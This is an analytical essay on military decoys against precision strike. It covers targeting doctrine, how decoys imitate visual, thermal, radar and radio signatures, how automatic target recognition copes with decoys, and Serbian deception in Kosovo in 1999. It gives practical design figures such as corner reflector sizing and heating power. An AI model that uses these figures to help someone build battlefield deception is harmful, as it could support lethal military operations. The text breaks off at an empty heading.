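# Decoys and deception against precision strike, from Kosovo 1999 to Ukraine and AI data centers

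## How precision strike works and where decoys interfere

A military decoy is a fake object or site that an army sets up to make an enemy mistake it for a real target. Confederate troops in the American Civil War painted logs black to pass for cannon, and in the First World War the British and the Germans put out dummy tanks of wood and painted burlap, according to the German broadcaster DW. In *To Survive, Deceive*, Hémez (2021) reports that British engineers made 8,400 dummy vehicles and other devices for a single operation in 1942. Most of these decoys were meant to mislead observers about how strong an army was or where it would attack.

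Precision-guided bombs, missiles and drones steer to a chosen point or object, which gave decoys another use. An army that cannot stop such a weapon in flight can still try to influence where the attacker sends it. Serbian forces tried this against NATO aircraft in Kosovo in 1999, and Ukraine has done it with wooden and inflatable launchers since 2022. Western armies had largely dropped decoys from their inventories by 2021, which Hémez, a French Army officer, attributes to the long years in which nobody contested their control of the air. He wants decoys back because better sensors have made equipment harder to hide.

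### The steps of a strike

US doctrine divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018). NATO's list is nearly the same but adds a step called "exploit" before the assessment (NATO, 2016). Suppose the target is a truck-mounted rocket launcher at the edge of a wood.

To *find* the launcher, the attacker needs a sensor to detect that something is there. The sensor could be a camera under an aircraft, a receiver that picks up radar, or a patrol on the ground. At this stage the launcher is only a detection that deserves a closer look. The attacker's staff may classify it as a potential target, keep watching, or drop it.

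To *fix* it, they turn more sensors on the spot and try to determine what the object is and exactly where it stands. Doctrine calls the first task positive identification, which can rest on visual recognition, the object's electronic emissions or other physical measurements. The weapon determines how exact the location must be. The U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023) gives the example of an enemy artillery battery. Cannon might need its position to within 150 meters, while attack aircraft could work with an error of a kilometer, presumably because the crew can search when they arrive.

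*Tracking* keeps sensors on the launcher until the strike has taken effect. If contact breaks, the staff probably have to fix the launcher again and may have to find it again. They also need to know its dwell time, which is how long a target of that type normally stays in one place. Even a reliable report needs fresh confirmation once it is older than the dwell time, because the launcher may have moved.

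Doctrine confusingly calls the decision step *target*. Officers check that hitting the launcher serves the commander's aims and that the law of war and the rules of engagement (orders on when a force may fire and at what) permit it. They estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Then they choose a weapon and an aim point, the place or object the weapon is assigned to, and someone with the authority approves the attack. The Joint Chiefs warn that this can take a long time.

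To *engage* is to pass the order and fire. Crews keep checking the target's identity during the attack in case something has changed. In the last step, *assess*, the attacker begins damage assessment, the effort to find out what a strike hit and what it did. The attacker first checks whether the weapon struck its target and roughly what it did there. A fuller assessment follows, based on more evidence.

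When one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapon, its crew can carry out nearly the whole sequence alone, with a much shorter approval process. This speeds up the attack, but it probably also leaves fewer people and fewer kinds of sensor to detect that a launcher is a plywood decoy.

Guidance improves only the engage step. A satellite-guided bomb flies to the coordinates it is given, so if those belong to a plywood launcher, better accuracy only makes the bomb more likely to destroy a decoy. If *r* is the share of the attacker's aim points that are real targets, and *h* is the chance that a weapon hits its aim point and destroys what is there, then the share of weapons that destroy something real is *r* × *h*. In a hypothetical case, half the aim points are decoys and better guidance raises *h* from 10% to 90%. Out of 100 weapons, the number that destroy real launchers rises from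 5 to 45, but so does the number that destroy decoys. Even with perfect guidance, only 50 would destroy real launchers. Once *h* is close to 1, the defender's main remaining option is to lower *r*.

Better measurement can correct other mistakes in choosing an aim point. A second sensor can reduce an error in location, and a new image shows whether the launcher has left. Measuring a decoy's position more exactly doesn't help the attacker, who has misidentified the object. Guidance and identification are less distinct for weapons with a camera and a human operator, because the operator can look again in the last seconds before impact.

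The Joint Chiefs list denial and deception measures among the characteristics that help define a target, and they warn that a wrong identification at the lowest level can do strategic damage, for instance by killing civilians. Under the U.S. Army's targeting manual, staffs sort reports into targets and suspected targets. A suspected target needs confirmation before anyone may fire at it, so a decoy has to pass this screening to draw fire.

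### Signatures, concealment and decoys

The filter works on signatures, which are anything a target gives off or reflects that a sensor can pick up. The Joint Chiefs' list of physical characteristics includes an object's shape, size and color, the way it reflects heat, light, sound and radar energy, and its own radar, radio and laser transmissions. Army Battle Lab's *Survivability* (2026), a card of advice for Australian soldiers, says that an enemy can pinpoint radios and mobile phones within 10 to 15 minutes, and that a camouflage net without thermal protection does not stop the enemy from seeing the soldier under it.

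Concealment means keeping a real target from being seen or recognized. The U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019) separates it from camouflage, which makes something blend in with its surroundings, but it is easier to treat camouflage as one means of concealment. Other means include cover, such as a barn or a tunnel, and dispersal, which is the spreading out of troops and vehicles. The Army Battle Lab recommends moving vehicles in small groups and spacing them widely at a halt, chiefly to limit what one enemy fire mission can destroy. Dispersal also aids concealment because a single truck is harder to notice than a column.

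A decoy produces a signature, unlike concealment, which suppresses one. The American definition of a decoy is broad: "an imitation in any sense of a person, object, or phenomenon", intended to deceive the enemy's surveillance devices or mislead the enemy's evaluation. It would include false radio traffic with no object behind it, but here the word means only a fake object or site. The definition is still useful because it distinguishes deceiving a sensor from misleading an evaluation. A decoy can deceive a sensor and still fail to fool an analyst who asks why a launcher would park there.

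Decoys and concealment depend on each other. According to the U.S. Army's *Employment Of Decoys*, part of an older deception manual, decoys divert attention from real objects only if camouflage hides those objects completely. If a fake launcher stands beside a plainly visible real one, the attacker can still strike the real one.

Telling real targets from decoys is called discrimination. One kind of discrimination error is measured by the false alarm rate, the share of decoys that the attacker mistakes for real targets. If the attacker examines ten decoys and mistakes eight for real targets, the rate is 80%.

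### What a decoy can achieve

Under the U.S. Army's deception manual, a deception succeeds only if the enemy's belief in it leads a decision maker to act, or refrain from acting, in a particular way. A decoy can meet that standard in four ways, each of which requires different evidence: it can absorb a weapon, use up the attacker's time, distort the damage count, or create enough doubt to prevent a strike.

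The most obvious use of a decoy is to absorb a weapon. Hémez writes that alternative targets lower the chance that the attacker hits a real one and make the attacker spend ammunition that may be expensive and scarce. Another chapter of the older U.S. Army manual likewise describes using up enemy ground and air attacks harmlessly. Firing may also reveal the attacker's position, which DW mentions as one purpose of Ukraine's wooden launchers. A decoy succeeds in this role if the attacker would otherwise have fired the weapon at a real target or cannot easily replace it, but a hit on a decoy saves little if the attacker has weapons to spare.

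Limited experimental evidence supports this. Hémez describes a US Army study from the late 1980s that used the Janus combat simulation to pit two armored companies, with 28 tanks between them, against a Soviet tank regiment. With decoys, the companies lost 18.3% fewer tanks and destroyed 4.5% more of the enemy's. They also became 28% better at detecting opponents, because the opponents reacted to the decoys. The benefit was clearest when the decoys stood in front of the real tanks. More than one decoy per tank brought no further gain, and four per tank could backfire because the trick became too obvious. But this was a simulated tank battle, and a tank crew under fire has far less time to check a target than a staff planning an air strike. The results make the effect plausible but don't show how large it would be against guided weapons.

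A decoy can take up an enemy's time even if it never draws fire. Someone has to examine each detection, and the Joint Chiefs concede that demand for intelligence collection has generally outpaced supply. The older U.S. Army manual gives a hypothetical example in which an enemy agent reports a flat display as real. The enemy then requests photographs, which show only lines. The photographs expose the deception, but the enemy has used reconnaissance that could have gone to the real operation. By the manual's standard, a decoy succeeds if it distracts the enemy from a real installation even for a moment.

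That bar is surely too low, since a moment's distraction matters only if something real benefits from it. A better test uses dwell time, which is how long a target stays in one place. If a launcher normally stays put for 30 minutes and the attacker needs 20 to identify it and approve a strike, then losing 15 minutes to a decoy gives the launcher time to drive away (the numbers are again invented). A decoy succeeds if a real target moves before the attacker is ready, or if the attacker spends sensor time on the decoy that was badly needed elsewhere.

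Corrupting the damage count is the only benefit of a decoy that begins after it is destroyed. The attacker's first assessment confirms that the weapon struck what the crew aimed at. A confirmed miss may lead to a second attack, but assessors will record a direct hit on a dummy tank as a destroyed tank unless someone examines the wreckage more closely. Hémez suggests adding fire or explosion simulators so that a decoy burns as the real thing would. These errors add up because assessors build their view of a whole force from reports on single objects. The tally of Serbian armor after Kosovo became a long dispute of this sort. The deception succeeds only if the attacker acts on the wrong count, for example by calling off the search for equipment that still exists or by sending ground troops against a force that it wrongly thinks is broken.

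Doubt differs from all of these because the attacker does not have to believe the decoy is real. If a staff know that some launchers in a district are fakes but cannot tell which, they may hold their fire or spend so long checking that they miss their chance. The U.S. Army's deception manual calls this ambiguity-increasing deception and says it should work best on indecisive commanders who avoid risk. The rules of engagement matter at least as much as the commander's temperament. If they require positive identification, unresolved doubt protects the real launchers. Without that requirement, an attacker with enough weapons can bomb every suspected launcher. The deception succeeds when the attacker holds back from a real target it could have struck. This is very hard to establish afterwards, since bad weather or a shortage of bombs could also have prevented the strike.

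These aims can conflict. A decoy meant to absorb a weapon works only if the attacker is, in the manual's phrase, "especially certain and very wrong". An attacker who discovers a few fakes loses that certainty, so the same decoys may draw less fire but protect the real launchers better. Hémez expects an enemy who knows about decoys to waste time on checks. He also warns that an enemy who sees through a particular deception will look harder for the real target, and he gives no way to predict which reaction will prevail. Planners have to decide which effect they want and how they will tell whether they achieved it. The Army manual calls for setting such measures of effectiveness during planning.

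### Decoy drones are a different thing

News reports also use the word "decoy" for drones that fly with an attack to help real weapons get through air defenses. In the 1991 Gulf War, American target drones circled Baghdad so that Iraqi crews would switch on their radars, and allied aircraft then fired radar-homing missiles at them. Hémez describes a newer version in which swarms of drones with radar reflectors flood the defender with false alerts.

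Like the plywood launcher, such drones are cheap objects meant to draw expensive missiles. But they have to deceive air defenders, who have minutes or seconds to decide, and they succeed when the defenders spend interceptors, turn on radars, or fail to stop the real missiles. Those results don't show whether fake equipment on the ground protects real equipment nearby, which is the only use of decoys covered here.

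## Choosing which signatures to imitate, and what gives a decoy away

A decoy has to reproduce only the signatures that the attacker's sensors can detect. Painted plywood may be enough against an enemy with binoculars, and imitating an engine's heat would be wasted effort. Designers therefore start by listing the enemy's sensors. Decoys of armored vehicles tend to have many signatures to copy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022), an article in the electronic warfare trade magazine JED, points out that most ground weapons lack stealth features and stand out to cameras, heat sensors and radar.

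### Visible light

A camera records reflected light, so a decoy needs the right outline, size, color and shadow. Inflated fabric can supply all of these. StrategyPage's *Blowing Up Fakes* (2010) describes inflatable tanks from the Russian firm Rusbal that can deceive analysts studying aerial photographs closely. How much finer detail a decoy needs depends on the resolution of the attacker's camera.

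The usual measure of how much detail an observer needs dates from 1957–58, when John Johnson, a US Army scientist, asked volunteers to look at scale models through image intensifiers, which amplify faint light. He measured the detail they needed in line pairs across the target. A line pair is one dark and one light stripe, or two pixels in a digital image. His figures are for a 50% chance of success, and users normally count the line pairs across the target's smaller dimension.

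Take a tank 2.4 meters high, viewed from the side by a camera whose pixels each cover 10 centimeters at a distance of one kilometer. The Johnson criteria then give these limits in clear air:

| Task | Line pairs | Pixels across the tank's height | Largest usable pixel | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect that something is there | 1.0 | 2 | 1.20 m | 12 km |
| Judge its orientation | 1.4 | 2.8 | 0.86 m | 8.6 km |
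| Recognize it as a tank | 4.0 | 8 | 0.30 m | 3 km |
| Identify the type of tank | 6.4 | 12.8 | 0.19 m | 1.9 km |

At 12 kilometers, a box the size of a tank would work as a decoy. At 3 kilometers, the decoy needs a turret, hull and gun in proportion, and at 1.9 kilometers it needs the features that distinguish one type of tank from another. From directly overhead, the smaller dimension is the tank's width, perhaps 3.5 meters, so pixels can be about 50 percent larger and still be usable.

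The Johnson criteria are rough guides. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, by Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, reports that the 1958 metric no longer reflects current research, and that later models account better for weather, scene content and object placement. It also reports little testing of how much observers differ.

Johnson's volunteers looked at models and succeeded when they named what each model represented. His numbers therefore show how much detail an observer needs to name a type of tank, which is also what an observer fooled by a good decoy does. Seeing that the tank is made of vinyl probably takes more detail. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine and Russia increasingly using advanced tank decoys*, which relays a Forbes report, describes decoys that look convincing until a drone comes close enough to show rounded corners and missing parts. Business Insider's *Inflatable tanks are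 being used on battlefields in Ukraine* calls the difference relatively easy for drone operators to spot. Distance may explain much of the conflict between these articles and StrategyPage's account of deceived photo analysts.

Polarization can also give away a decoy whose paint matches the real target's. Reflection can polarize light, so its waves vibrate more in one direction than in others, and the effect depends partly on the material. *Potential application of visible passive imaging polarimetry* (2005) uses this to compare steel with wood, ceramic and cardboard decoys that have the same paint, color and surface structure. Few attackers are likely to carry a polarization camera, but copying only color doesn't protect a decoy against one.

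### Thermal infrared

A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects emit. It works at night and shows a vehicle as a pattern of warmer and cooler areas. A tank that has just driven has a hot engine deck and exhaust and warm running gear, and firing heats its barrel. An unheated decoy can at best pass for a tank that has been parked for hours.

Builders therefore add heaters. Forces News reports that one maker of inflatable decoys builds in a heat source. The outlet says this makes the decoy look right on radar, but a heater has no useful effect on a radar echo. Chinese manufacturers advertise replicas with simulated heat, according to TechRadar's *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s*, but those are sales claims.

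Heating a decoy takes modest power. A fake engine deck of two square meters, held at 30°C in 10°C air with a light wind, would lose roughly 600 watts, about a third by radiation and the rest to the moving air. Heating it for ten hours would take about 6 kilowatt-hours. A small fuel burner can supply that easily, but a battery would be heavy.

Getting the heat pattern right is harder. A heater in the middle of an inflatable may produce one diffuse glow where a tank has several distinct hot areas. Thin fabric also warms and cools with the air within minutes, whereas tens of tons of steel warm slowly in the morning and stay warm after sunset. A decoy that matches a parked tank at noon can look too cold in the evening. *The Strategic Role Of Decoys In The Conflict In Ukraine* describes some builders using metal parts to get closer to the correct heat signature, but a thin metal sheet stores far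 less heat than armor.

### Radar

A radar transmits radio waves and measures the echo. Engineers express the echo's strength as a radar cross section, in square meters. The cross section depends on the object's material, shape and size relative to the wavelength, and on the angle from which the beam arrives. Fabric reflects little, so radar can image what lies beneath it. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys*, by the Finnish radar satellite company ICEYE, includes an image of a probable submarine visible under a tarp. For the same reason, a radar beam may pass through an inflatable tank with hardly any echo.

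A corner reflector is the cheap remedy. It consists of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. An incoming wave bounces off all three and heads back the way it came. When the plates are triangles, the largest echo the reflector can return is

σ = 4πa⁴ / (3λ²)

where *σ* is the radar cross section, *a* is the length of each edge along which two plates meet, and *λ* is the wavelength. With an edge of 0.30 meters and a wavelength of 0.03 meters, which many imaging radars use, *a*⁴ is 0.0081 and *λ*² is 0.0009. Their ratio is 9, and multiplying by 4π/3 gives about 38 square meters.

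Merrill Skolnik's textbook *Introduction to Radar Systems* lists radar cross sections of about 100 square meters for a car and 200 for a pickup truck at microwave frequencies. These values are only orders of magnitude, because a vehicle's echo changes sharply as it turns. One 30-centimeter reflector has a smaller echo than either vehicle, but the echo grows with the fourth power of the reflector's edge length. An edge of 38 centimeters gives about 100 square meters and 46 centimeters gives about 200, so metal plates small enough for one person to carry can return as much energy as a truck.

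An echo of the right strength is enough to fool only a crude radar. A synthetic aperture radar, or SAR, combines the echoes it collects along its flight path into a detailed image. A corner reflector appears there as a single bright point, while a tank produces a group of points, from places such as the angle between turret and hull, and their pattern changes with the direction of view. The tank also blocks the beam, which leaves a dark shadow on its far side. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) reviews research in which a network that received only the shadow still identified the vehicle correctly 77% of the time. An inflatable with a few reflectors inside may have the right brightness but almost no shadow.

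An attacker could also identify the reflector by comparing its echo at two radar wavelengths. By the formula, halving the wavelength quadruples the peak echo, from 38 to about 151 square meters in this example. A real vehicle is unlikely to follow the same rule because it has a mixture of flat, curved and broken surfaces.

More elaborate decoys use metal structures to copy the whole pattern. In June 2026 the Danish Armed Forces set out several kinds of decoys, including metal ones of this type, and ICEYE imaged them from space. ICEYE says it can pick out decoys because of good images, repeated passes at different angles and recognition software, and that resolution alone is not enough. But ICEYE sells this service, and it does not report how many decoys it exposed or missed. The trial therefore shows that the Danish military considers metal decoys worth testing, but not how well they work.

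### Radio transmissions

Radio interception works only if the target transmits. A receiver can measure a signal's frequency, timing and strength, and sometimes an operator can understand the message. Two receivers in different places can each take a bearing, and the transmitter lies where the bearings cross.

A fake command post needs radio traffic, and a fake air defense site may need something that imitates radar pulses. DSIAC's *An Overview of Decoys Used in the U.S. Military* (2023), from a US defense information center, describes how decoys developed from inflatables to devices that work in the electromagnetic spectrum. A US Army brigade combined inflatable guns with radio emitters in an exercise to lure its opponents into attacking and revealing their positions, according to The War Zone's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery*.

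A decoy's signal has to come from the right place and follow a believable routine. An emitter a few hundred meters from the dummy suggests two separate objects. A transmitter that runs all day is suspicious if real crews switch theirs off to avoid detection. A recorded exchange that repeats is also suspicious. Silence is less so, because disciplined units transmit as little as they can.

An intercepted signal often prompts a closer look. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, published in War on the Rocks, gives a first-hand account of a fake radio call made from a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk in January 2025. The caller pretended to be in a trench and in need of help, because nobody at the command post knew which side held that trench. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two Russian soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out to check the position. Although the call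 involved no fake object, a planner who adds an emitter to a dummy launcher should also expect the enemy to check it, probably with a different sensor.

### Evidence that builds up over time

A decoy is most convincing in a single image, because an attacker who keeps watching can also check whether it behaves like equipment in use.

The first clues that a tank is a decoy are on the ground. A real tank weighs tens of tons and leaves deep ruts, while soldiers can carry an inflatable one in from a van. StrategyPage describes a trailer from the era of the early rubber tanks that printed track marks where each decoy was to stand. The marks must also follow a plausible route, since a real tank in the middle of a field would have left tracks on its way there.

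A working gun needs a crew, ammunition and fuel, so a gun with no footprints or visiting trucks around it may be a decoy that soldiers set up and then left alone. A drone may also film the setup and show four soldiers carrying a "tank". Forces News reports that most of one maker's inflatables go up within minutes, which gives drones less time to catch this.

Movement is harder to fake than appearance. Crews can deflate a decoy and inflate it elsewhere, which the same maker recommends to create doubt. In photographs taken a day apart, the decoy would look like a vehicle that drove overnight, but continuous video would show it collapse. A decoy that stays in place for hours may be exposed mainly by its stillness if real equipment of that type normally leaves after 30 minutes.

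Firing is particularly strong evidence that a gun is real. A howitzer produces a flash, dust and a hot barrel, and radar can track its shell back to the gun. Builders can add flashes and smoke to a decoy, but it fires no shell for radar to track. An attacker who has linked several bombardments to one position has good reason to believe a real gun stood there, but not that it is still there.

A decoy's heat should change along with its other signs of activity. A real engine warms up before the vehicle moves and cools for hours afterwards. A heater that gives off the same warmth at midnight and noon, in a vehicle that has left no fresh tracks, doesn't match normal use. A timer can improve the imitation, but someone still has to refuel the burner, and each visit leaves new footprints.

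These clues matter only if the attacker has the time and sensors to collect them. A drone crew that strikes a launcher two minutes after finding it can't tell whether it would have stayed in place all week.

### Why several sensors are harder to deceive

Each sensor measures a different physical property, so a material that produces the right signature for one may not for another. A fabric decoy has the right shape in a photograph but returns little radar echo. A corner reflector supplies the echo but doesn't reproduce the heat. A heater warms the engine deck but doesn't change the decoy's shadow in a radar image. The builder can add parts for each sensor, but they make the decoy heavier, more expensive and slower to move.

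The signatures must also agree in place and time. If radar locates a metal object at one end of a field while the thermal camera shows a warm engine at the other, the combination is implausible even if each reading is plausible alone. Suppose a decoy passes a camera check 80% of the time, a thermal check 60% of the time and a radar check 50% of the time. If the results are independent, it passes all three only 24% of the time. They are probably not fully independent, since a careful builder tends to do well on all three, and analysts who already believe a launcher is present may be less skeptical of the next image.

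*Measuring and Predicting Sensor Performance for Camouflage Detection in Multispectral Imagery* uses images of hidden targets at a test site in Munich, taken in bands from visible light to long-wave infrared. A target that was hard or impossible to see in one band could be clear in another. The targets were nets, artificial turf and an artificial hedge rather than fake tanks, but the finding should carry over to decoys, whose makers must also match many wavelengths at once.

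An attacker has to own these sensors and get them over the target at the same time. Clouds block cameras, and a satellite may pass only a few times a day. A decoy that several sensors together would expose can still draw fire from a unit that has one drone.

### What tests of automatic recognition have measured

Software increasingly does part of this checking, and published claims about it conflict. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the Washington research institute CSIS credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that can deceive the human eye. In *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, the Institute for the Study of War, also in Washington, judged in 2025 that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets on their own and still relied on people.

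A false alarm rate for actual decoys would help to settle this. The 2025 and 2026 tests described here do not provide one, because they mostly measure how well software identifies real vehicles. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of up to 99.6% on thermal images from a public benchmark. Such a score is little evidence of how well software handles decoys if the test contains none.

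Shaya's experiments give a stronger reason for caution. He trained an image-recognition network on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicle types, and on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian types. Then he blanked out either the vehicle or its surroundings, retrained the network on the altered images, and measured how often it classified the vehicle correctly. Each result is an average over three training runs.

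| Input to the network | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle blanked out | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network still identified the vehicle type correctly 73.3% of the time on MSTAR with no vehicle in the image, because the ground around each type was distinctive and appeared in both the training and test images. In new scenes the background caused errors, and accuracy rose when Shaya removed the background. A second network, which its developers had trained on about 180,000 radar images, relied on the background even more.

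Software that relies on the surroundings may accept a poor decoy in a typical firing position, or it may fail to recognize a real launcher beside an unfamiliar barn. The results show that a 99% benchmark score does not prove that the software identifies a vehicle from the details of the vehicle itself.

The radar's viewing angle affected accuracy about as much as the scene did. When the radar looked down at an angle 15 degrees away from the nearest one in the training images, average accuracy was 57%. It fell to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Shaya also tested a reference library in which only a few vehicle types lacked training images at the test angle. With a 45-degree gap, the network identified those types correctly 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had images at that angle. It mostly misclassified them as types that did have images at that angle. A new decoy is also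 missing from the library, so software that must choose among known vehicles will presumably classify it as the one it most resembles, which is what the decoy's builder wants.

One solution is to design the software to reject objects that aren't among its known targets. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained networks to recognize ten target types in radar images and reject look-alikes, or "confusers". They trained on three look-alike types and held back others for testing. Before a network classifies a vehicle, it reduces the image to a list of numbers. Training increased the magnitude of that list for targets and pushed it towards zero for look-alikes. They averaged the magnitude across an ensemble of networks and rejected any image below a threshold. They trained 25 networks for each amount of real training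 data, from none to 250 images, and used simulated images for the rest.

The method tracks both errors that matter here, accepting look-alikes and rejecting real targets. It sets the threshold to maximize the share of look-alikes rejected minus the share of real targets rejected. This design would suit a test of decoys well. But the look-alikes were other vehicles that happened to resemble the targets, whereas decoys are built to copy them, so error rates measured with such look-alikes would probably be too optimistic for decoys.

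Research on deceiving radar software has stayed in simulation. *SAIPAS* (2025) studies using corner reflectors to make recognition models misclassify a target, and states that nobody had physically demonstrated such an attack. For models that work with ordinary images, the main difficulty is that training pictures differ from battlefield ones. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) warns that models trained on civilian data may do poorly on military vehicles. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes 289 vehicle images cut from three videos of the war in Ukraine, because most pictures in its main military set are sharp and centered on the vehicle. A pilot field trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness*, used physical decoy mortar positions, but tested them against ground-based artillery sensors, optical devices and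 the naked eye.

The War on the Rocks article suggests that a new decoy may work only briefly, until the attacker has confirmed examples and retrains its software to label them as fakes. The article's author, who founded a company that develops decoys, calls this a hypothesis, since outsiders cannot observe how the software classifies objects.

### Real targets dismissed as fakes

An attacker can also mistake a real target for a decoy, and every check that exposes fakes carries this risk. If a real launcher passes each of three independent checks 95% of the time, it passes all three only 86% of the time, so an attacker who requires all three would dismiss about one in seven real launchers. Raising the rejection threshold in a system like that of Flynn and colleagues also causes more real targets to be rejected.

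Behavior can also make a real vehicle look like a decoy. A tank with a broken engine is cold and motionless, and rain may have washed out the tracks it left. A vehicle whose crew keeps the radio off and stays under cover looks much like one with no crew. Good concealment removes some of the evidence that a vehicle is real.

A real vehicle benefits as much when software fails to recognize it as when software judges it to be fake. In 2026 Russian forces painted trucks with bold stripes to confuse drones that use image recognition. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas explains in Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) that the paint makes vehicles look unlike the pictures on which developers trained the software. He expects any one pattern to work only briefly, until developers retrain the software on thousands of striped vehicles. *Domain shift-robust object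 detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) tests a similar weakness with photographs of seven types of military vehicle under foliage, nets or multispectral covers. The camouflage hides the vehicles' distinguishing features, so telling similar vehicles apart is harder than finding them.

A defender could try to exploit this by making a real launcher look like a bad decoy, for example with a crooked plywood panel and no visible crew. But the launcher would be in plain view, and its survival would depend on the attacker not wanting to waste a weapon. An attacker with cheap drones to spare may hit it anyway.

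## Hiding the real equipment as well: Serbian practice in Kosovo

Yugoslav forces in Kosovo hid most of their equipment and put decoys in the open, rarely leaving a real launcher in plain view. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, from 24 March to 9 June, to make its president, Slobodan Milosevic, end the violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, then a Serbian province. Yugoslavia by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, and its army was mostly Serbian. NATO bombed both fixed targets, such as bridges and power stations, and fielded forces, meaning troops, armor and artillery in the field. Most of the decoys were used in the campaign against fielded forces.

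### Dummy guns, bridges and roads

The decoys were made from cheap materials. After the war NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, sent about 30 specialists to Kosovo to examine the strike sites. Newsweek's *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (Barry and Thomas, 2000) quotes one of them as admitting that "we were spoofed a lot". The team described fake artillery pieces made of long black logs on old truck wheels, and a fake launcher for small anti-aircraft missiles, built at two-thirds scale from the metal-lined paper of milk cartons. The metal lining would have reflected some radar energy, though the builders may not have chosen it for that reason.

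The same team reported a fake bridge made of polyethylene sheeting stretched across a river, about 300 yards upstream of a real one. NATO "destroyed" it many times. Presumably the sheeting was easy to replace, and each new photograph showed a bridge still standing. Unless the builders also camouflaged the real bridge, pilots would have seen two bridges close together and picked the wrong one. The Independent, a London newspaper, covered the same findings but described the logs as fake tanks. Newsweek's version is probably right, because a log on two wheels looks much more like a towed gun.

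*NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (Lambeth 2001), a study by the research institute RAND for the US Air Force, also describes wood-burning stoves with their chimneys tilted to resemble gun barrels, and tank decoys made of milk-carton material. Some decoys held containers of water, which warmed in the sun and imitated the heat of a vehicle or a recently fired gun. Water stores heat well and needs no fuel, but twenty liters cooling by 15°C would supply a fake engine deck's 600 watts for only about 35 minutes. The trick would have worked best in daylight, or for a small hot spot such as a gun barrel.

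There are fewer details about where the decoys stood. A source in KFOR, the NATO-led force that entered Kosovo after the bombing, told The Times (1999) of a "huge number" of dummy tanks and artillery pieces. Some stood beside dummy bridges, with strips of black plastic sheeting laid across the fields as fake roads, which would have made up for the lack of vehicle tracks. Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft over Kosovo, writes in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (2019) that many of the decoys were away from the major roads. *A-10s over Kosovo*, edited by Haave and Haun (2003), includes a map of tank decoys near Presevo, just outside the province, and a photograph of a decoy missile launcher.

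*Liberation Of Kosovo* (Fisk, 1999), published days after the war, quotes an unnamed Yugoslav military official in Belgrade who said that missile crews fired, drove off and left mock-ups in their place. He claimed that NATO needed at least 12 hours to find the firing point in photographs and return to bomb it, so the real batteries moved every 12 hours. If this is true, the decoys were especially well placed, since each stood where a real battery had just fired.

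Other claims by the same official are harder to accept. He said that army technicians had taken apart an unexploded Tomahawk cruise missile and concluded that it homed partly on heat. Reservists therefore burned tires beside major bridges and painted the roadways in several colors, believing that different colors give off different amounts of heat. Fisk describes red, yellow, purple and green rectangles still on bridges in southern Kosovo, so the painting did take place. The theory is doubtful, because Tomahawks of that period navigated by terrain height, satellite signals and stored pictures of the ground.

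The official had an obvious interest in making NATO look foolish, and he also asserted that NATO bombed civilian targets on purpose because it could not find the army. Glišić's *Vojska Jugoslavije u ratu protiv NATO 1999. godine iz ugla srpskih medija* studies how what was then the best-selling Belgrade daily covered the army's performance, and treats that coverage as part of an information war. NATO officers had their own interest in talking about decoys, which were a convenient explanation for poor results. In May 1999, with the bombing still under way, The Christian Science Monitor's *Serbs' bunker history helps them stand up to bombs* reported that military sources at NATO headquarters were already blaming cardboard tanks and dummy planes for fooling pilots.

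People who examined the ground afterwards described the decoys, and pilots photographed at least one, so there is little doubt that they existed. It is much less certain how many there were and what they achieved.

### Dispersal and hiding places

The Yugoslav army had dispersed long before the bombing began. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a RAND study for the US Army, traces this to the spring of 1998, when Yugoslav units were fighting the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an ethnic Albanian guerrilla force, in small battle groups. A typical group had a company of infantry, one or two platoons of tanks, half a battery of artillery or mortars, and a few engineers and anti-aircraft guns. *Revisiting the Lessons of Operation Allied Force* (Andrew, 2009) puts company-sized units at 80 to 150 people and around six armored vehicles. A pilot who found one group had only a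 handful of targets and learned little about where the next group might be.

NATO did see a large concentration of troops once, but could not attack it because peace talks were under way. General John Jumper, who commanded US air forces in Europe, recalled watching 40,000 Serbian troops gather north of Kosovo during the talks in early March and then move in. Lambeth thinks the chance to do serious damage from the air disappeared once they had spread out.

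Crews then parked in barns, churches, woods and villages and switched off their engines to save fuel, which would also have let the vehicles cool. Survey teams learned after the war that soldiers had buried missile launchers, thrown rugs over fuel trucks, and disguised tanks as haystacks and other armored vehicles as trees. Elsewhere in Yugoslavia, according to Fisk, the air force hid some of its MiG-29 fighters at night among trees beside a motorway, with farm machinery and metal sheeting around them to confuse anyone studying photographs.

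Vehicles that had to move did so at night or under cloud, and British Harrier pilots reported seeing nothing moving by day. Yet Nardulli and colleagues report that the number of Yugoslav ground troops in Kosovo more than tripled during the bombing.

Soldiers also seized civilian cars and drove them from village to village to expel the inhabitants, which Haun saw from the air. NATO's rules barred attacks on civilian vehicles, so this disguise could protect the soldiers even when a pilot knew who was inside. Using cars also let them leave their tanks under cover. Lambeth estimated that about 20 men in a single vehicle could terrorize a village.

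### The conditions that made hiding easy

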